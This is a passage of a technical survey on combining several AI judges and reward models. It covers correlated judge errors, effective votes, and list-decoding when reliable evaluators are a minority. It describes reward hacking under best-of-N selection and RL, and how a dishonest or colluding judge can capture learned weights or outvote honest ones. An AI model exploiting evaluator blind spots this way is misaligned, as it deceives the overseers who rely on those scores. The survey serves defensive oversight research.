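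Learned weights can also give one dishonest judge too much influence. Suppose eight honest judges give the better response in every pair a 70% chance of winning, and a ninth gives the worse response 100%. The average still favours the better response, at 62%. But if all scales must be positive, maximizing the likelihood puts the ninth judge's scale close to zero and makes the others' very large, so the ranking follows the ninth judge. With nine honest judges instead of eight, the ranking would follow the honest judges. Using only each judge's preferred response also prevents this attack, because the ninth judge cannot gain weight by claiming certainty. In the geometric median, no judge's pull can exceed a force of one.

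### Correcting judges with human labels

Both the geometric median and the learned weights work poorly when judges are usually too lenient or too strict. Acharya and colleagues assume that working judges are unbiased, but in their own measurements on UltraFeedback, three Claude 4.5 models scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the GPT-4 reference scores, and several smaller models scored it too high by similar amounts. Two of those lenient models, Nemotron-9B and Gemma-4B, made up the majority of the smallest panel. When most judges on a panel are too lenient, the geometric median tends to be too high as well.

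A few human labels can reveal such a bias. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a study in which 14 models checked AI-written feedback on faulty Python programs. About 9.7% of their outputs were malformed or missing. Majority voting reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected reduced the error to 2.8%, probably because the judges were more likely to miss a mistake than to invent one. A statistical correction for each judge's bias reduced it to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of human labelling.

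## What happens when the evaluators make the same mistakes?

When most evaluators make the same mistake, they form the largest consistent subset, and the method discards the evaluators that were right. This can happen without an attacker. In the best-documented test, nine LLM judges from seven model families shared so many errors that they provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

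### Errors that pass every consistency check

In the earlier example, three responses have true qualities 0, 2 and 5. Suppose response 2 contains an invented citation, so every evaluator overrates it by one point. The evaluator that compares responses 1 and 2 reports a difference of 3 instead of 2. The one that compares responses 2 and 3 reports 2 instead of 3, and the one that compares responses 1 and 3 correctly reports 5. Since 3 + 2 = 5, the reports are consistent, and the method returns (0, 3, 5). Every residual is zero, so no evaluator looks suspicious.

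The same thing happens in the general linear model. If every evaluator responds to x + u instead of x, evaluator i reports A_i(x + u), and the stacked error is Au. The consistency checks described earlier multiply the reports by a matrix C for which CA = 0, so CAu = 0 and the checks don't detect the error. If only some evaluators share the error, their reports conflict with the others', but the method still selects the larger group. Solving the problem exactly instead of approximately doesn't help, because x + u is the exact solution.

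### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics measures how much a panel loses when its errors are correlated. Suppose the errors of k evaluators each have variance v, and every pair has correlation φ. The variance of their average error is then

v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

For independent evaluators, it would be v divided by their number. The effective number of votes is the number of independent evaluators that would give the same variance:

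k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

This equals k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. If the correlations differ between pairs of judges, φ is their mean. For k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, which is 2.56.

A panel can have a high effective number of judges and still be wrong. If every judge scores every response exactly one point too high, that constant error adds nothing to the correlation between their scores, so the judges can look independent even though they share a bias.

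Measuring φ also requires the correct answers, because they show which judgments are errors. The correlation between raw scores is a poor substitute because accurate judges give similar scores. Acharya and colleagues found mean score correlations of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third, and inferred ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 effective votes. But two perfect judges would have a score correlation of 1, so these ceilings are probably too low.

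### Nine judges from seven model families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli, a researcher at Apple, directly measured how AI judges' errors correlated. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of these three datasets and took the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two AI responses.

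Each judge gives one answer per item, so the accuracy of the majority vote is also the accuracy of the largest consistent subset.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote, % correct | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge, % correct | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
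| Dawid-Skene, % correct | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Predicted for independent votes, % correct | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

For the last row, Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but kept their individual error patterns. On the first three datasets, the simulation also let error rates vary with how much the human annotators disagreed. Differences in difficulty, measured this way, explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% when difficulty was divided more finely, into ten levels. Some items may be hard for language models but not for people, which would help explain the correlation but wouldn't make the votes more useful.

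On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. Nine random guesses among three labels would include the correct label 97.4% of the time, but the nine judges' answers included it on only 94.9% of items.

The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the items on which they disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but reviewing every item with any disagreement would mean checking 681 items and would still miss the 29 unanimous errors.

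Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had given the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, since the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

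Human errors are correlated too, but less strongly. Kohli estimated from the distribution of human labels that ten annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets.

### Evidence from other panels

The correlation φ shows whether judges fail on the same items, but not whether they give the same wrong answer, which matters more for the largest consistent subset. Suppose three of five judges miss a question with ten options. If they chose wrong answers at random, all three would differ 69% of the time, leaving the two correct judges as the largest group. If all three gave the same wrong answer, they would outvote the correct pair.

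*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

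Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more alike. When Kim and colleagues used individual models to judge the others, the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

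Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the three language tasks that Kohli used. They provided 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges. On MNLI, the formula implies a mean correlation of about 0.49. A different panel of 32 judges, which rated comments as toxic or not, provided 1.68 effective votes.

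Li and colleagues point out that the number depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate. At estimating how human opinion divides between the labels, the 32 judges did about as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. These figures are far below 32, but on two of the tasks they are well above the figure for errors against a single correct label.

They also found that the most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel. Replacing one or two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate increased both the panel's accuracy and the diversity of its errors in every case. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. Panel accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the search for replacements needed human labels.

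*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether a different kind of evaluator makes different mistakes. It uses two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. The paper compares them with three LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on seven benchmarks with human judgments.

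The researchers then checked the three LLM judges' verdicts on 84 items that Jev had got wrong with high confidence. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50.3% expected if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors almost as often. Human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of Jev's confident errors, so it is again debatable whether some of them are errors.

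In one of the benchmarks, human raters gave 36.3% of their grades for essays by English learners at levels 4 and 5, whereas neither Jev nor any of the LLM judges gave more than 4.2% of its grades at those levels. The largest consistent subset of such a panel would grade too strictly even if no judge malfunctioned. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions. The Decider was an exception, because with one of its answer formats it was about as accurate as a human rater on these essays, though the researchers could not explain why.

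### What contradictions can reveal

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the smallest possible panel, two models that each judge whether a claim is true. Suppose the models accept false claims at rates p_1 and p_2, and their errors have correlation φ. By the definition of correlation, the share of false claims that both models accept is

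p_1 p_2 + φ√(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the effect of correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, when the weaker model makes every error that the better model makes.

Pairing models from different families can make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often both accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading their judgments from both their text output and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the mean error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8%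 to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Better accuracy had a larger effect. Pairs of models accepted 13.3% of false claims when their verdicts came from their text output and 9.1% when they came from the first type of probe. Both methods were set to accept the same number of claims. The term for independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

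The method can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Each model judges two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must have accepted the false one, so two models that do this share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, with one true claim and one false claim in each pair, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the error goes undetected.

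No consistency check can find those four errors. If the false claim had been the true one, the same answers would have been correct, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether both models are right or both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the number of contradictions is the best possible lower limit on shared error. The best upper limit is the number of pairs in which both models accept the same claim. If that happened in 90 of the 100 pairs, we could conclude from the answers only that the models share an error in between 6 and 90 pairs.

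In the tests, after removing the models' general tendency to answer "yes", contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text output, depending on the dataset. With probes, the figure was as low as 5% on one dataset. Checking for contradictions works worst on models that answer consistently, which are the ones most people would choose as judges.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. On familiar datasets, it ranked a random shared error above a random correct agreement 82% of the time, where chance is 50%. On datasets it hadn't seen, this fell to about 65%. The detector worked just as well when it used only one model's internal activity, so it seems to detect signs that a model is wrong rather than a pattern specific to shared errors.

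### Is correlation or aggregation the bottleneck?

Kohli concludes that the correlated judges are the problem and that better aggregation can't fix it. Acharya and colleagues conclude that a panel's reliability comes from robust aggregation, not from using several judges. They also prove that their error bound for the geometric median still holds when the judges are correlated. The two conclusions don't conflict, because they concern different failures.

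Suppose three judges report 7, 7 and 4. If the true score is 7 and the third judge has failed, the mean of 6 is wrong by one point and the median of 7 is right. If the true score is 4 and the first two judges share a bias, the mean is wrong by two points and the median by three. Robust aggregation, such as taking the median, makes the result worse in the second case because it gives less weight to the only correct judge. The reports are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them alone which method to use.

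The proof by Acharya and colleagues covers the first case, because it assumes unbiased working judges and a minority of failures. Correlation leaves the size of the error bound unchanged but lowers the probability that it holds. That probability is now at least

1 − 1/(h²N),

where h is the slack from the previous section and N is the effective number of votes. Here the correlation in N describes how often judges come close to the truth on the same items.

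This guarantee is too weak for the panels that Acharya and colleagues tested. The slack must be below one half, so the formula gives a probability above zero only if N is greater than 4. They measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, which limit N to about 2.2 however many judges one adds. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails for their three-judge panels, where N is about 1.5. They suggest that it would be useful for 10 to 30 judges with a correlation of 0.2 and a slack of 0.2, but their formula requires N to exceed 25 at that slack, and a correlation of 0.2 keeps N below 5.

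The geometric fact behind the bound still holds, but correlated errors affect how often most of the reports on an item are close to the truth. If three judges each fail independently on 10% of items, at least two fail on 2.8% of items. If they always fail on the same items, all three fail on 10%, and the panel is no more reliable than one judge.

The two studies also tested different kinds of failure. Acharya and colleagues replaced individual judges' scores at random, which favours a method that relies on the remaining judges. Kohli studied judges' natural errors on tasks with two or three possible answers, where no answer can be extreme. The majority was wrong on 7% to 28% of items in these tasks, far more often than Acharya and colleagues' judges typically produced unreadable output.

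Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is too strong. The established methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, but giving all the weight to the best judge, which is also a weighting scheme, would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. The accuracy-weighted vote that Kohli tested gained almost nothing, probably because the judges' accuracies were so similar that the weights rarely changed the outcome.

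Finding the best judge requires human labels, and which judge is best depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on SNLI, at 84.2%, but its accuracy on MNLI was 68.3%, lower than the majority vote's.

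## What changes when the judged system is optimised against the panel?

Optimisation favours whichever outputs the panel overrates. An error too rare to affect an average over many outputs can determine which output is selected, or what a model learns in training. Combining several evaluators removes many of the errors that only one of them makes, but not the errors they share.

### How selection finds errors

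In best-of-N selection, a model writes N outputs for the same prompt (N here is the number of outputs, not effective votes), the panel scores them, and the overseer keeps the one with the highest combined score. Even if an evaluator's errors average zero over all outputs, they don't average zero over the winners, because an overrated output is more likely to win. Selection can therefore raise the score without a matching gain in real quality, which is called reward hacking.

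In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect with reward models that differed only in their random training seeds. When one of their largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for random summaries. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave the same chosen summaries only 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain appeared only in the scores of the model that chose them.

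Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The usual objective is the average reward minus λ times a penalty, the KL divergence, for moving away from the original model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution, in which the probability of output y is proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

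where r(y) is the reward. Overrating an output by one point multiplies its relative probability by e^(1/λ), which is about 7 for λ = 0.5 and 22,000 for λ = 0.1. If the reward is the mean of three reward models and only one of them makes the error, the factor for λ = 0.1 drops to 28. If all three make it, the factor is still 22,000.

### Three reward models and N outputs

Suppose three reward models score outputs whose true quality lies between 0 and 9. They report the quality exactly, with two exceptions:

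- Each model independently overrates 1% of outputs by 30 points.
- One output in 1,000 has a trait, such as a confident tone, that makes all three models overrate it by 30 points.

The overseer combines the three scores by mean, median or minimum and keeps whichever of N outputs has the highest combined score. The table gives the chance that at least one output has an inflated combined score, in which case the overseer keeps an inflated output.

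| N | Independent errors, mean | Independent errors, median | Independent errors, minimum | Shared bias, any of the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 95% | 2.9% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 26% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

One error adds 10 points, which is enough to inflate the mean. The median is inflated only if two models err on the same output, and the minimum only if all three do. Inflating the median as often as the mean therefore takes about 100 times as many outputs. None of the three rules reduces the shared bias.

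The largest consistent subset gives the same result as the median here, because two models that both add 30 points agree with each other. If independent errors varied in size, the overseer could remove nearly all of them by discarding any output on which no two models agreed, but the shared bias would remain.

The minimum looks best in the table only because every error there raises a score. Suppose two models both correctly score one output 8 and another 5, and a faulty third model scores them 0 and 10. The minimum is 0 for the better output and 5 for the worse one, so the worse one wins. It also wins under the mean, by 6.7 to 5.3, but the better output wins under the median, by 8 to 5.

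### The first ensemble experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained five small ones on its preferences. To imitate disagreement between people, they reversed 25% of the preference labels in some tests. They then selected the best of up to 12,500 outputs by the mean of the five small models' scores, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

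With correct labels, all three rules kept improving the outputs as N grew. With noisy labels, selection by the mean eventually made the outputs worse, but selection by the minimum or with the disagreement penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent this decline. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

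Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and found little difference between the rules. Reward models trained on comparisons can each add a different constant to all their scores for a prompt, which makes the median and the minimum across models meaningless, so they first gave the models a common zero point. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to one from the unoptimised model.

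| Reward models | Rule | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | none | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining | mean | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining | mean | 90.0% |
| Five, different pretraining | median | 88.9% |
| Five, different pretraining | minimum | 88.3% |

The mean probably did well because most errors were moderate, so using all five scores helped more than guarding against extreme ones. Different pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule.

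Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was general quality, and lost numerical detail when the goal was factual accuracy. The reward models rewarded the same changes, so combining them didn't correct these errors.

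### What the mean keeps and what disagreement shows

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this pattern through the covariance of the evaluators' errors. Suppose the errors of k evaluators have variance σ² and mean correlation φ. By the formula in the previous section, the error of their mean has variance

v = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

Now measure disagreement by the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. If the evaluators have the same offset for a given prompt, the expected disagreement is

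σ²(k − 1)(1 − φ)/k.

The error variance of the mean and the expected disagreement add up to σ², so disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging cancels. With four evaluators, σ² = 1 and φ = 0.5, the error variance of the mean is 0.625 and the disagreement is 0.375. With φ = 1, all the error variance remains in the mean and the evaluators never disagree.

When every evaluator endorses an error, a filter has no disagreement to use. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal such errors. The consistency checks in the previous section have the same limitation.

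Their guarantee for a finite number of candidates assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with the same v. The expected overrating of the winner, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, is then at most

√(2v ln N).

The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the N outputs is at most twice the first bound. The winner's combined score is at least as high as the best output's, so if its quality is lower, its error must be higher by at least as much. The shortfall in quality therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest of the N errors, and on average each of those two errors is no further from zero than the first bound.

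With N = 32, σ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the first bound is 2.63 for one evaluator, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for an unlimited number of evaluators. Increasing N to 1,024 raises the bound for four evaluators to 2.94, so the extra search more than cancels the benefit of adding three evaluators.

The formula can greatly underestimate how much the winner is overrated when the assumption about extreme errors fails. In the example with errors of 30 points, the winner for N = 1,000 is almost always overrated by at least 10 points, and usually by 30. The mean of the three models has an error variance of 3.87 and an average error of 0.33, so the formula would put the winner's average overrating at 7.6 points at most. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N selection suffers from reward hacking when N is large.

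### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and N, using normally distributed errors. The winner's average overrating never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound.

They then tested five reward models from three families. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept 120 problems for the final test. On 44 of these, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. The best single reward model picked a correct answer on nine problems, the mean of all five on 12, and the minimum on 13. A disagreement penalty also picked correctly on 13, as did weights chosen to reduce error variance. A difference of one problem is too small to favour any of these rules over the mean, and all of them failed on most of the 44 problems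 that had a correct answer.

Moving from one reward model to five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all possible panels (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). An earlier test with two answer-writing models compared one reward model with a panel of four that had about 1.5 effective votes. For the two answer-writing models, the panel reduced the winner's overrating by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. The test used only one panel, so part of the difference may come from which models it contained.

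Measuring the shared error requires a separate reference measure of quality, and noise in that reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by every evaluator. In a simulation where the true v was 0.625, one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.626, while two references with independent noise gave 0.623. Real references may not work as well, because two reward models from different families, both kept out of the panel, had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

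Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee for bounded scores that doesn't assume normal tails. With 80 pairs of answers to estimate the error variance, the guarantee was too weak to be useful in any of 855 settings. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Training against several judges

The finite-candidate guarantee still holds when a system chooses new outputs in response to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero and none are extreme. Training can break this condition by moving the model towards outputs that the panel overrates.

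*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model on school mathematics, using evaluators' confidence that its answers were correct as the reward. With one evaluator, accuracy rose above 90% but collapsed when training continued, while the reward kept rising. Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Most of the evaluators endorsed the wrong answers, so the same text can sway several judges at once. Giving the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy remained stable when the share was 10%.

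Adding evaluators can even make training converge more reliably on the wrong target. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble of independently drawn reward models grows, training on their mean approaches training on the average reward of the whole population they come from. The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of models. If the population average is biased, a larger ensemble doesn't remove that bias from the result.

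Shared training data also limits what an ensemble can achieve. In the model of preference learning in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the possible gain in quality grows roughly with the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the comparison term is the smaller one, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The upper bound applies however one uses the comparisons, so training five reward models on the same data doesn't raise it.

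Disagreement between judges can still help against errors they don't share. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges. Training on the mean of the judges' scores gave a test score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 for Gemini alone and 0.338 for DeepSeek alone. The researchers then removed the influence of the roughly 5% of outputs on which the judges disagreed most, and the test score rose to 0.347. They did this by replacing each of those outputs' rewards with the average for the other outputs to the same prompt.

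A different pair, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.364 when Liu and colleagues also gave more weight to the more confident judge. But GPT-4o-mini graded the test as well, so this result may partly reflect its preferences. On science questions with known answers, the best ensemble scored 41.2%, barely above the best single judge's 40.6%.

### Why a bad minority can become a majority

In the example with three reward models, at least two are wrong on only 0.13% of outputs. An overseer who checked a random sample would conclude that bad evaluators are almost always a minority. But when the overseer picks the output with the highest median score out of 1,000, at least two models are wrong about that output 73% of the time. Selection acts like an adversary who chooses which output counts without being able to change any scores.

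Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed such a shift in training. GPT-4o-mini rewarded a model for meeting written criteria, and three stronger judges checked its verdicts. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria. Among criteria it had newly credited since the previous check, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 10.3%, which covers all criteria, but their rise shows that a growing share of the new rewards was undeserved.

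With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. That judge's errors fell into the same categories as GPT-4o-mini's, in nearly the same proportions. The criteria were another shared weakness. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges that scored overall quality without them preferred the original.

The group of bad evaluators also changes from one output to the next. In the three-model example, each model judges 98.9% of outputs correctly, and any pair can be wrong about a particular winner. All three are equally accurate, so removing whole evaluators or weighting them by average accuracy doesn't help. The worst-case thresholds from earlier sections protect the choice only if the number of bad evaluators stays below the threshold on every output that could win.

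Adding evaluators helps little unless their errors are independent. With five reward models instead of three, the chance that independent errors inflate the median score of at least one of 1,000 outputs falls from 26% to 1%. The chance that most of the panel is wrong about the winner falls only from 73% to 64%, because the shared bias affects all five.

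## Can the truth be recovered when reliable evaluators are a minority?

The truth can be recovered, but not from agreement alone, because colluding evaluators can outnumber the reliable ones. An overseer can produce a short list of answers that contains a good one, then use a few trusted labels to choose from it. The overseer can also edit the judged text and see how the scores change.

### Returning a list instead of one answer

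Suppose ten evaluators score one response, and the overseer knows only that at least three are reliable, so the reliable fraction β is at least 0.3. Four evaluators report 3, three report 7 and three report 9. The largest consistent subset is the four evaluators who report 3, but 7 and 9 also have enough support to be the true score. No fourth value can have enough support, because ten evaluators can't form four separate groups of three. In general, at most 1/β values can each have the support of a fraction β of the panel, so a list of all such values is short and must include the truth.

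This is a simple case of list-decodable learning, in which a method returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives an efficient method for noisy reports with many attributes. It works because false reports close to the honest ones can't shift an estimate much, and those far away form separate clusters. The method gives each report its own estimate but confines all the estimates to a small ellipse. It removes reports that distort the ellipse too much, since they must be outliers. It then clusters the remaining estimates, repeats the procedure within each cluster and returns one candidate per cluster.

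Let σ be the largest root-mean-square deviation of the reliable reports from the truth in any direction. For any η up to 1/2, the list has at most 1/((1 − η)β) candidates, and at least one of them is within a constant multiple of

σ√(ln(2/β)/(βη))

of the truth. For β = 0.3, setting η = 0.5 allows up to six candidates. Setting η = 0.16 reduces this to three but makes the error bound about 1.8 times as large.

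The overseer has to choose a minimum for β in advance. If only two of the ten evaluators are reliable, a list of answers with at least three supporters may leave out the truth. Lowering the minimum to 0.2 fixes this but allows up to five candidates.

### How accurate a short list can be

Adding evaluators doesn't guarantee that a short list of candidate scores will contain the exact true score. Suppose a very large panel scores one response, and the reliable 30% have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The bad evaluators can choose their scores so that the whole panel's scores are spread evenly over a range 5.85σ wide, with half a bell curve beyond each end. A bell curve containing 30% of the panel then fits under this distribution wherever in the range it is centred, so the true score could be anywhere in the range.

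A single estimate in the middle could be wrong by as much as 2.9σ. Three evenly spaced candidates reduce the largest possible error to just under σ, and 12 candidates reduce it to about 0.24σ.

With many unknowns, the list has to grow much faster. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They prove that guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes a list of about

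exp(C ln²(1/β)/ε²)

candidates, where C is a constant. The number of unknowns doesn't affect this size, but halving the error multiplies the exponent by four. If ten candidates were enough for one level of accuracy, it would take roughly 10,000 to halve the error. A short list can therefore separate answers that are far apart, but it can't remove small biases.

### When evaluators answer different questions

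The limit of 1/β holds when each report supports only one answer. If evaluators score different items or comparisons, a report can fit many answers, and more than 1/β candidates may survive. In the earlier example with x_1 = 0 and five reported differences, if only two of the five evaluators are sure to be reliable, 1/β is 2.5, but six answers fit at least two evaluators: (0, 2, 5), (0, 2, 1), (0, −2, 1), (0, 4, 7), (0, 4, 5) and (0, 4, 1).

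*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the full set of plausible answers when up to q of the k sensors are under attack. The set contains every answer that fits all the sensors in at least one group of k − q. It is finite if every such group determines x, but if some group does not, an attack can leave infinitely many answers. In the example, if evaluators 1 and 5 had both reported x_2 = 2, their reports would have fitted every value of x_3.

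The overseer may not need to choose from the list. All six answers in the example rank response 3 above response 1, so this conclusion holds even if three of the five evaluators are bad. Tan and colleagues use the same idea to control a vehicle by choosing an action that is safe for every plausible state. Finding all the plausible states is NP-hard in general. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) avoid this step in a follow-up, *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, by calculating a cautious bound on what is safe.

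An AI overseer could similarly release a response only if every candidate score is high enough. But a minority of colluders could then block any response. With β = 0.3, three of ten evaluators can put a score of 1 on every list.

When sensor readings are noisy, each candidate value becomes a range. Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, give an example in which two of three sensors are under attack. The true state is 4 and the noise is at most 0.1. The attacked sensors read −6.00 and −6.02, and the intact one reads 3.93. The largest consistent subset would be the attacked pair. The set-based method returns two ranges, from −6.12 to −5.90 and from 3.83 to 4.03, and the second contains the true state.

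This method tolerates attacks on all but one of the sensors, even if the attacker switches targets over time. Instead of an honest majority, it assumes the overseer knows the maximum number of attacked sensors, a limit on the noise, and a range that contains the initial state. It also assumes that the intact sensors, whichever they are, are enough to determine the state. For AI judges, the noise limit may be the hardest of these assumptions to justify, because a single unusually large honest error could remove the truth from every range. The method must also check many groups of sensors, and a careful attacker can make the number of ranges grow over time.

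### Choosing from the list with trusted labels

Charikar and colleagues use the term "semi-verified learning" for learning from many untrusted reports and a few verified ones. They expect about log(N) verified reports to be enough to choose among N candidates.

Suppose ten judges each score the same 1,000 responses, and their reports form three groups that agree internally, each giving a complete list of scores. The overseer picks a response on which the lists disagree, finds its correct score and discards every list that has it wrong. If the scores the overseer finds are exact, each check removes at least one list, so two checks are enough. The overseer then has scores for all 1,000 responses, even if the correct list came from the smallest group.

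The overseer can rule out false lists more reliably by checking responses on which the lists disagree than by checking at random. If a false list differs from the truth on only ten responses, 50 random checks have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Noisy labels require more checks. In the setting that Chen and colleagues study, the number of trusted reports needed is proportional to ln(N)/ε², where ε is the permitted error.

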